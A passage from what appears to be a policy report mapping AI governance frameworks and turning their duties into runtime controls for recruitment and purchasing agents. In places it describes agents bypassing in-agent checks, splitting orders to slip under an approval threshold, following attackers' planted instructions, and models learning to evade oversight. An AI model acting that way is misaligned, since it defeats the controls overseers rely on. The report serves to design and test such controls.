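This fails for the stop function. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers halting a system while it is running. NIST's MANAGE 2.4 covers both that and taking a system out of use permanently. Singapore's AI Verify 9.4.1 covers a manual for deactivating or phasing out a model, including what happens to its data and to users who depend on it. The EU provision overlaps with NIST's on the emergency stop, and NIST's overlaps with Singapore's on retirement. But the EU and Singapore provisions have almost nothing in common, since a manual for retiring a model won't help a recruiter who wants to stop the agent halfway through a batch of rejections.

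Two sets that each overlap a third need not overlap each other. For example, if A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, then A and B share 2, and B and C share 3, but A and C share nothing. Some other chains do allow a conclusion about A and C. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. If A contains all of B, and B overlaps C, then A must overlap C. But if A is only a part of B, A may not overlap C, because the overlap between B and C may lie in the rest of B.

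Joining two published crosswalks through a shared provision can produce a false match. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the part of ISO/IEC 42001 on internal organisation, which includes how staff report concerns, to AI Verify's provisions 9.1, 9.3 and 9.4. NIST's 2023 table matches 9.4 to the category on choosing methods and metrics. Joining the two tables through 9.4 would suggest that a whistleblowing channel helps an organisation choose its metrics. Both tables could still be right, because each mapper may have had a different part of 9.4 in mind.

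Even labels that can be combined in theory need care. Scarfone and colleagues warn users not to assume that one provision supports a second in the same way that the second supports a third, because each table has its own purpose and assumptions. The safe method is to use the chain of tables to find candidate matches, then read the first and last texts side by side.

### Agreement between mappers

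Two experts who built the same crosswalk separately would probably disagree about some rows. For the frameworks compared here, we found no study measuring how often human mappers agree or how accurate automated mapping is. NIST's advice to have colleagues review a sample is sound, but it doesn't establish how often mappers agree.

Anyone who measures agreement between mappers should look beyond the raw percentage, which can be high even when they rarely agree on which provisions are related. Suppose two mappers each examine the same 100 pairs of provisions and each mark 10 as related. They agree on 88 pairs, but most of those are obviously unrelated. Of the 16 pairs that at least one mapper marked as related, they agree on only 4. Two people each marking 10 pairs at random would agree on about 82 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.82)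 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The same problem affects automated mapping. In this example, a program that marked every pair as unrelated would agree with either expert 90% of the time and produce an empty crosswalk. A fair test would measure how many real matches the program found, how many of its matches were false, and whether it chose the right labels. It would also include provisions that use similar words but impose different duties, such as the two meanings of "deactivate" above. Huang and colleagues go beyond mapping by using a language model to turn regulations into machine-readable rules for agents, so a wrong match in their system could block or permit an action.

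### A test for conflict

Under a stricter test than companies often use, AI frameworks conflict only if no design satisfies them all, where a design includes both the agent and the way an employer runs it. If D₁ is the set of designs that the first framework permits, D₂ the set that the second permits, and so on, the frameworks conflict only if D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ is empty. When companies complain that AI rules conflict, they sometimes mean that the rules differ or that following all of them is expensive.

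The direction of inclusion here is the reverse of that in a crosswalk, because a stricter rule has more content but fewer designs satisfy it.

The test should also cover only designs that actually screen applicants in all the countries concerned, because an employer could comply with nearly every AI law by not using AI. The frameworks need to be checked all together, not only in pairs. Suppose one law lets an employer store applications in Frankfurt or Singapore, a second in Singapore or Virginia, and a third in Frankfurt or Virginia. Any two of these laws share a permitted location, but no location is permitted by all three.

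Most laws that appear to conflict can both be followed. One may simply be stricter than the other. If one country requires an employer to keep logs for at least six months and another for at least twelve, keeping them for twelve satisfies both. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in a 1963 case about avocados. Federal rules let Florida growers pick them from certain dates, while California rejected avocados with less than 8% oil. The court found that growers could comply with both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

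Duties can also differ in kind. New York City requires advance notice to candidates and the EU will require a human overseer, so the employer has to do both, and doing one especially well doesn't excuse it from the other. Etemad warns that companies that follow only the most stringent rule can miss local duties like these.

A framework may also have no rule on a point, in which case it permits every design and can't conflict with another framework. But it is easy to mistake a missing word, such as "agent", for a missing rule. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 papers and noted that neither the EU nor the United States had a governance framework specifically for agents. The EU's general definitions still cover agents, so a crosswalk should record a general duty there rather than leave the entry blank.

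Two laws contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids and a company can't separate the situations in which they apply. The duties to keep logs and to delete personal data don't contradict each other, because an employer can separate its records and data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act. Voluntary frameworks need separate treatment, because a company that followed a statute over incompatible advice from NIST would break no law.

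### Federal policy and state law in the United States

The most prominent claims of conflict concern American states. In December 2025, as part of a national AI policy, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and the Department of Commerce to list the ones it considered onerous. His order singled out Colorado's 2024 statute on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups.

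Colorado's 2024 statute requires companies to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It doesn't require them to falsify scores, so its text doesn't support a contradiction with federal law. Suppose the recruitment vendor finds that its agent rejects more women because it penalises career breaks. Federal employment law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by sex, so the vendor can't lower the pass mark for women. But it can stop counting career breaks if they don't predict job performance. That design satisfies the federal rule and would be good evidence of reasonable care in Colorado.

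The case would be harder if career breaks did predict performance, because dropping them would make the ranking less accurate. This is the strongest version of the objection in the order. But the statute's definition covers only unlawful differences in treatment or impact, and US discrimination law generally lets an employer defend a criterion that the job requires. The disagreement is mainly about how much inequality a government should tolerate for the sake of accuracy.

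An executive order directs federal agencies and doesn't repeal a state law. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. American courts set aside a state law when a company can't comply with both that law and federal law, which is close to the test above. They may also do so when a company could comply with both but the state law obstructs the purpose of a federal statute. A design that passes the test could therefore still be subject to a state law that a court later strikes down.

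Federal policy can also change what a state law means in practice. Colorado's 2024 text gave companies a defence in some cases if they followed the latest version of NIST's framework. If NIST removes material on diversity and fairness, a company might do less testing for bias and still claim to follow the latest version. The company would still have a duty to take reasonable care, but following the framework would be weaker evidence that it had done so.

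### The EU, China and the United States

Chinese and European rules are more similar than might be expected from their politics. China's personal information law, much like the GDPR, lets people refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if a machine alone made it. A recruiter who genuinely decides each case can satisfy both laws. China has also required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU requires machine-readable marks. The technical details differ, but a vendor can normally put both kinds of mark in the same file.

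Access to logs is a better candidate for a contradiction. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Act lets European authorities demand the logs that the provider of a high-risk system controls. If a Chinese vendor kept its European customers' logs in Shanghai and the Chinese authorities refused permission, it might have to break one of the two laws, though it could be disputed whether a European market surveillance authority counts as a law enforcement body under the Chinese law. One design can satisfy both laws, because a vendor can keep those logs in Europe from the beginning. The contradiction would therefore arise only for a vendor that already stored them in China.

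The clearest conflict is between American and Chinese rules on what a model may say. Under a July 2025 order, US federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers haven't deliberately built partisan or ideological judgements into their answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. China's 2023 measures require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A model that behaved the same way everywhere could hardly satisfy both.

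The American order covers what federal agencies buy, and the Chinese measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. One unchanged product could not satisfy both texts, but a vendor can comply with both by selling differently configured versions, as software companies have long done for other reasons. Neither text would normally apply to an employer's internal recruitment agent.

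## From legal text to working controls

Once the employer knows which duties apply to its recruitment agent, someone has to turn them into software settings, procedures and records. A programmer can implement some duties with little help, but others are so open-ended that two competent engineers would build different things and could both say they had followed the text.

### What makes a requirement buildable

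An engineer can implement a requirement directly if it specifies an actor, an event that software can observe, a condition that is either true or false, a response, and the evidence to keep.

The AI Act's duty to keep logs can almost be programmed as written. The actor is the employer, the event is an attempt to delete a log entry, the condition is that the entry is less than six months old, the response is to refuse the deletion, and the evidence is a record of the refusal. But six months is only the minimum, and data protection law can override it, so a lawyer has to set the retention period before a programmer can build the control.

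Article 15's requirement for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is much further from a working control. It names an actor, the vendor, but no event, and no program can test whether something is appropriate. The vendor first has to write a narrower rule, such as one requiring the records service to refuse any request from the agent for a file outside the current vacancy and to log the refusal. That rule has all five parts, but it covers only a fraction of Article 15, chosen by the vendor.

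### A method for translating duties

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for this kind of translation. It starts from documents such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. These documents set aims for an organisation but do not list an agent's possible actions or set rules for them, so an organisation could follow one faithfully while its agent ran without effective limits.

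The method has five steps. The first is to extract the objective from the text, such as making sure that access is authorised and auditable. The second is to rewrite it as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

- a is whoever acts: a person, an agent or a sub-agent.
- x is the type of action.
- r is the protected resource or the outside effect.
- φ is the precondition.
- δ is the decision: allow, deny, escalate, only log, or rewrite the action.
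- ε is the evidence that the control produces.
- o is the accountable owner.

For example, a rule might allow only approved suppliers to receive purchase orders. The purchasing agent (a) tries to create an order (x) against a supplier's record (r). The software allows the order if the supplier is on the approved list (φ) and otherwise denies it (δ). It keeps a signed record of the decision (ε), and the purchasing department owns the rule (o). The owner is easy to leave out because the software runs without one, but someone has to answer for the list if it is out of date.

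In the third step, the organisation decides whether software can sensibly enforce the rule while the agent works. Koch gives six criteria:

| Criterion | Favours a runtime control | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The organisation must prevent the harm beforehand | People can mainly judge the harm afterwards |
| Observability | Software can see the relevant facts before the action | Important context is missing or emerges later |
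| Clarity of the rule | The rule is crisp | The rule needs open-ended interpretation |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Evidence | Logs show clearly what the control did | The evidence is ambiguous |

Two of the criteria, timing and reversibility, affect how useful a runtime control would be, while the other four affect whether it would work. A discriminatory rejection is hard to undo, so a control that stopped it beforehand would be very useful, but recognising such a rejection takes human judgement. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and doesn't weight them. By default, ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person.

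In the fourth step, the organisation assigns the control to one or more of four layers. The governance layer holds the aims, owners, thresholds and exceptions. The design layer covers what engineers fix before the agent starts, such as its tools and credentials. The runtime layer checks actions as they happen, and the assurance layer consists of logs, audits and incident reviews. In the last step, the organisation names the evidence and the owner for every control.

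Runtime controls usually belong at the point where tool calls leave the agent, because software can inspect the action there before it has any outside effect. Kaptein and colleagues explain that a check inside the agent's own program is weaker because an agent that can write code could in principle bypass it, and because nobody can audit or update the check separately from the agent.

Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and hasn't tested the method on a real agent, so the method is best used as an agenda for a design meeting. People who use it there do have to say which part of a duty they are leaving to somebody's judgement.

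### A purchasing agent with a EUR 5,000 limit

The paper's worked example is an agent that searches suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The company has five requirements for it:

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime control | Where the control goes |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | High | A restricted supplier directory, and a check before each order |
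| A person approves purchases above EUR 5,000 | High | An approval gate that checks the amount and the approver's identity |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials, and checks on particular tools and actions |
| Supplier ranking stays fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audits, human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging during the task, then storage and replay |

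Koch chose the EUR 5,000 threshold as an illustration, and neither ISO nor NIST prescribes a threshold. The EUR 5,000 limit makes a good runtime rule because the amount is available to the software before the order goes out, and comparing it with the limit gives an unambiguous result.

The threshold is also easy to get around by splitting an order. If the company needs EUR 8,000 of laptops, the agent could place two EUR 4,000 orders, and both would pass. This could happen innocently, for instance because two catalogues each have half the stock. To catch split orders, the software has to add up the earlier orders, which turns a check on one action into a rule over the execution path.

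The ranking requirement fails for a different reason. Suppose one supplier has ten years of punctual deliveries and another opened last month. Ranking suppliers by past deliveries protects the company from delays, but the new supplier may never get a first order. Whether this is fair depends on what the company owes to new suppliers, which the software cannot determine from the facts it has before ranking. "Contestable" mostly concerns what happens later, when a supplier complains and somebody has to reconsider the ranking.

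The company could write a precise rule anyway, such as giving price 60% of the score, and software could enforce it perfectly. But a person would still have to decide whether 60% is fair, because the check would only confirm that the agent had used that number.

### Human approval before a rejection

The same method works for the recruitment agent. The table applies the seven parts to two of the agent's duties. For the discrimination duty, it covers only what software can check.

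| Part | Approval before rejection | Avoiding unfair discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Acting principal (a) | The agent, on behalf of a named recruiter | The agent, across all its rankings for the employer |
| Action (x) | Sending a rejection | Ranking further applicants |
| Resource or effect (r) | One candidate's application | Each group's chance of an interview |
| Precondition (φ) | An authorised recruiter has approved this exact email for this candidate | Each group's invitation rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate |
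| Decision (δ) | Allow; otherwise hold the email and ask a recruiter | Continue; otherwise escalate to a person who can pause the agent |
| Evidence (ε) | The recruiter's identity, the time, the email and the files on the screen | Rates by group, the reviewer's reasons and any change to the agent |
| Owner (o) | Head of recruitment | Head of human resources, advised by an employment lawyer |

The approval rule settles a question that the AI Act leaves open, because Article 14 doesn't generally require approval in advance. Nannini and colleagues think the risk assessment should determine when it's needed. They consider later review insufficient if an action is irreversible and, without approval in advance, would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer could reasonably conclude that rejections meet this test, since a candidate who has read one may accept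 another job the same day.

After that decision, the rest is ordinary engineering. The email service sends a letter only if it finds a matching approval, and the agent cannot create approvals. Each approval applies to the exact text, so the agent can't get one letter approved and send another. The vendor can test the control by trying to send a rejection with no approval, with an expired approval, and with one word changed after approval.

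When a control holds an agent's action for human review, Nannini and colleagues recommend tracing which planned steps depend on that action and suspending only those. A hiring agent, for example, could continue to confirm receipt of applications and book other interviews while 30 rejections wait for a recruiter to review them.

A rule triggered only by emails would miss an applicant whom the agent rejects by leaving them at the bottom of the ranking until the vacancy closes. The employer could fix this by keeping the vacancy open in the system until a recruiter has approved the outcome for every applicant.

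People must still judge whether the recruiter really considered the case. Software can make the recruiter open the application and the old file before the "approve" button works, but it can't verify that the recruiter read them. European data protection authorities don't accept a token approval as human involvement, so the employer could keep complete and accurate records of the process and still be in breach.

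### Why discrimination translates only in part

A single rejection rarely reveals discrimination, so the software has to compare groups. Suppose the agent has ranked 200 men and 150 women for similar posts, and the employer has invited 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The invitation rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's rate is about 73% of the men's. This is below the 80% threshold in the table, a rule of thumb that US enforcement agencies adopted in 1978, so the software alerts the reviewer. EU law has no equivalent fixed number, so an employer there would have to choose and justify its own.

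The alert doesn't establish that the employer broke the law. The gap might come from a penalty for career breaks, which the vendor can remove, or from an accounting qualification that the job really requires. A ratio of 0.95 wouldn't show that the agent complied with the law either, because the agent could still have rejected one woman for mentioning her pregnancy.

The software shouldn't close the gap itself by inviting more women until the ratio reaches 0.8, because the US bans different cut-offs by sex. The decision in the table is therefore to escalate to the reviewer, who looks for the cause.

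The check also depends on data such as applicants' ethnicity or disability. Many employers don't record these, and data protection law restricts collecting them. If the software has no data on a group, it raises no alert about that group, and a careless manager could read the lack of an alert as a good result.

Other parts of the duty fit in the design and assurance layers. The vendor can withhold photographs and dates of birth from the agent, though the agent could still infer an applicant's approximate age from a graduation year. Before release, the vendor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings.

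Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that many tasks given to agents have no single correct output against which to measure accuracy. Their example is allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention. Choosing eight people for interview is similar, because two good recruiters could draw up different shortlists. They also criticise the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which leaves out private employers' recruitment systems and takes place only periodically, although an agent's behaviour can change between assessments.

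### Harmonised standards and the presumption of compliance

In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to supply the thresholds and tests that a small vendor would rather not invent itself. The Commission first asks the European standards bodies to write them. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which draft the standards in a joint committee. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

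Citation creates the presumption of compliance, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Each cited standard also includes an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, giving the vendor an official mapping with legal consequences.

Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, stresses that publishing a standard doesn't by itself give the presumption of conformity. The standards bodies could in theory adopt a blank document. The legal advantage is defensible because the Commission checks the standard, which can take months or years.

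The European Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts. Nannini and colleagues report that the bodies may publish these six directly after a positive vote at the public enquiry, without a later round of voting. They also mention that the risk management draft alone drew more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of it.

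By late October 2026, the Commission had cited one standard, and the others were still in development.

| Standard | Subject | Main AI Act article | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Data quality and bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
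| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. The standard doesn't change much for someone building controls for an agent, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". It covers how a vendor organises its work, including how the vendor identifies the requirements that apply to each system, chooses a way to meet them and monitors the system after sale. Under the standard, the recruitment vendor would have to decide how to handle approval before rejection, but the technical details belong in the standards that aren't finished.

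It is also somewhat unclear what the presumption covers. The 2024 wording of Article 40(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, applies it to high-risk systems and the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, as far as the standard covers them. Section 2 includes logging, oversight and cybersecurity, while the quality management duty, which EN 18286 addresses, is in Section 3. The Commission cited EN 18286 under the Act and evidently expects the citation to have some effect, but a vendor shouldn't assume that following the standard shows that its agent's stop function complies.

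Outsiders can't easily influence these details, because most of the drafts are confidential until the public enquiry. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters especially for job applicants. If the bias standard sets a threshold for acceptable differences between groups, its drafters will have settled a question that many people would expect legislators to answer.

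### Why NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 don't give the presumption

A vendor that follows NIST's framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has cited neither document. The Commission also considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for EN 18286.

Nannini and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, whereas EN 18286 deals with risks to people outside it. For example, one wrongly rejected job candidate who never complains is a negligible risk to the vendor, but that candidate may go another six months without work.

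The vendor can still use the certificate as evidence. Smith notes that a provider may rely on any standard, or its own specification, if it documents how its choice meets the Act's requirements. The vendor could reuse its supplier reviews and training records, for example, and add an assessment of harm to candidates. This approach takes more work than following a cited standard and leaves the burden of proof with the vendor.

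International standards don't always contain requirements that developers can implement either. ISO/IEC 27090, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, covers prompt injection and the misuse of chains of tools, but Nannini and colleagues classify it as guidance without testable requirements. The draft guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is written for systems that present separate outputs to a reviewer. That works when a recruiter reads rejections one at a time, but not when several agents pass work to one another. No one has published a mapping between the international, European and telecommunications standards on AI security, so a vendor that sells worldwide has to make its own.

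For general-purpose models, the Commission hasn't even requested harmonised standards. Model companies have the code of practice instead, which doesn't carry the presumption.

### Cyber Resilience Act standards

The Cyber Resilience Act has its own standards, which are further along for ordinary software than for agents. The standards bodies published the first on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of support. More than 30 standards are in preparation, many for particular products such as operating systems, browsers and password managers.

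The product categories that Nannini and colleagues list don't include AI agents. The nearest are browsers and smart-home virtual assistants, and the drafters of the browser standard explicitly excluded browsers with built-in AI agents. A company that adds an agent to its browser can therefore no longer use the most relevant standard, even though the agent makes the browser harder to secure. It can follow the general principles but must decide for itself how they apply when a web page contains instructions for the agent.

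### Rules written for machines

Developers are already turning legal texts into code while the standards bodies work. A machine-readable policy is a rule in a formal language that a program can evaluate before each action. Rego is a common language for this. Huang and colleagues designed a system that produces rules in Rego and links each one to its source.

Code has advantages over a policy document. The employer can test it against old cases, see exactly what changed between two versions and apply it to every agent on the same day. The link from a rule to its legal source helps an auditor, but a rule labelled "Article 14" may still check the wrong thing.

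Even careful human work on this material contains mistakes. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, built a reference base linking fourteen legal instruments around the AI Act. The method documents each link from one law to the other, then reconstructs it starting from the second law. This revealed six incorrect article references, three inaccurate descriptions of a link's legal character, and one link whose two published descriptions differed. Such errors would do little damage in a footnote, but a policy engine would act on them.

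To check its own rules, an employer could have a lawyer and an engineer translate an article into code. A second lawyer, who hasn't seen the article, would then describe in plain language the duty the code enforces. Differences between the description and the article show where the translation lost something.

Some designs leave unclear cases to a language model. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines fixed rules for forbidden actions with a model that assesses ambiguous ones. It illustrates the design with an email agent but does not evaluate it. In the agent's activity log, a language model concludes that the condition "after email is generated" has been met. Ordinary software could have checked this reliably from the email's status. A model makes more sense for a question such as whether a rejection letter is insulting,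 where no simple test exists and somebody can review the borderline cases.

### What tests of runtime controls have found

The figures on runtime controls are promising but incomplete. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested is one encouraging case. ToolSafe, a 2026 study that Koch cites, found that checking each step reduced harmful tool calls during attacks by 65% on average, which still left about a third of them. The agents also completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks, perhaps because an agent that doesn't follow an attacker's instructions is more likely to finish its own work.

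Earlier results were worse. In Agent-SafetyBench, from 2024, no agent scored above 60% for safety. In WebGuard, from 2025, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores now mainly show where the field started. Koch also cites a finding about how to test, which may stay relevant for longer. A model that behaves safely in its text doesn't reliably do so in its tool calls, so a vendor that only reads its agent's replies could miss the most important failures.

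Koch wants evaluations to report wrongly blocked actions, delays and extra human review as well, but gives no figures for them. They can decide whether a control is usable. Suppose 1% of the recruitment agent's 4,800 daily actions are harmful and a monitor catches 89% of those, the share of violations that Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected:

| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Harmful actions stopped per day | Harmless actions stopped per day | Review time at 2 minutes each |
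|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43 | 95 | About 4 hours 35 minutes |
| 0.2% | 43 | 10 | About 1 hour 45 minutes |

At the 2% rate, more than two thirds of the alerts are false, and recruiters would soon learn to dismiss them. The detection rate is the same in both rows, so a vendor that advertises only that rate leaves out the share of alerts that are false, which is what the employer most needs to know.

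The time and money a check takes depend on its design. Comparing a supplier's number with a list takes almost no time. If a second language model needs two seconds to assess each action, the 12 actions on an application take 24 seconds longer, which no candidate would notice. A customer on the telephone would notice a two-second delay before every step. The employer also pays for the 4,800 extra model calls a day.

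### When a passed check misses the point

The case for automating compliance is strongest for checks that people do badly. In the studies described earlier, reviewers looked at each action for only a few seconds and missed many of the agent's excessive ones. Software applies the same rule consistently all day, and the vendor can rerun every check after changing the model.

Nannini and colleagues give a further reason to enforce limits outside the model. Language models learn from text that contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and later training may accidentally reward a model for doing the same.

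The objection is that a company may come to treat passing the check as fulfilling the duty. Koch warns that translating a broad requirement into a control can narrow it into a misleading rule. The two orders for EUR 4,000 pass the spending check, though the company wanted a person to look at large purchases. The recruiter who clicks "approve" without reading passes the approval check, and an agent with equal invitation rates can still treat an individual unlawfully. Automation could make this worse, because people are less likely to ask further questions when they see that every check has passed.

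Automatic checks are much better at finding breaches than at proving compliance, so the objection applies more to passes than to failures. If the email service sent a rejection without an approval, the employer knows that something went wrong and when, but an approval for every rejection shows only that the recruiters clicked to approve. Removing the checks would bring back the breaches they catch without making anybody more attentive to the purpose of the rules.

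Separately and less often, the employer can have people check whether a rule is achieving its purpose. For the approval rule, recruiters could reassess 20 rejected applications a month without seeing the agent's ranking or the earlier decision. If they would have invited six of those candidates, the approval process isn't working well, even if the software recorded a valid approval for all 20.
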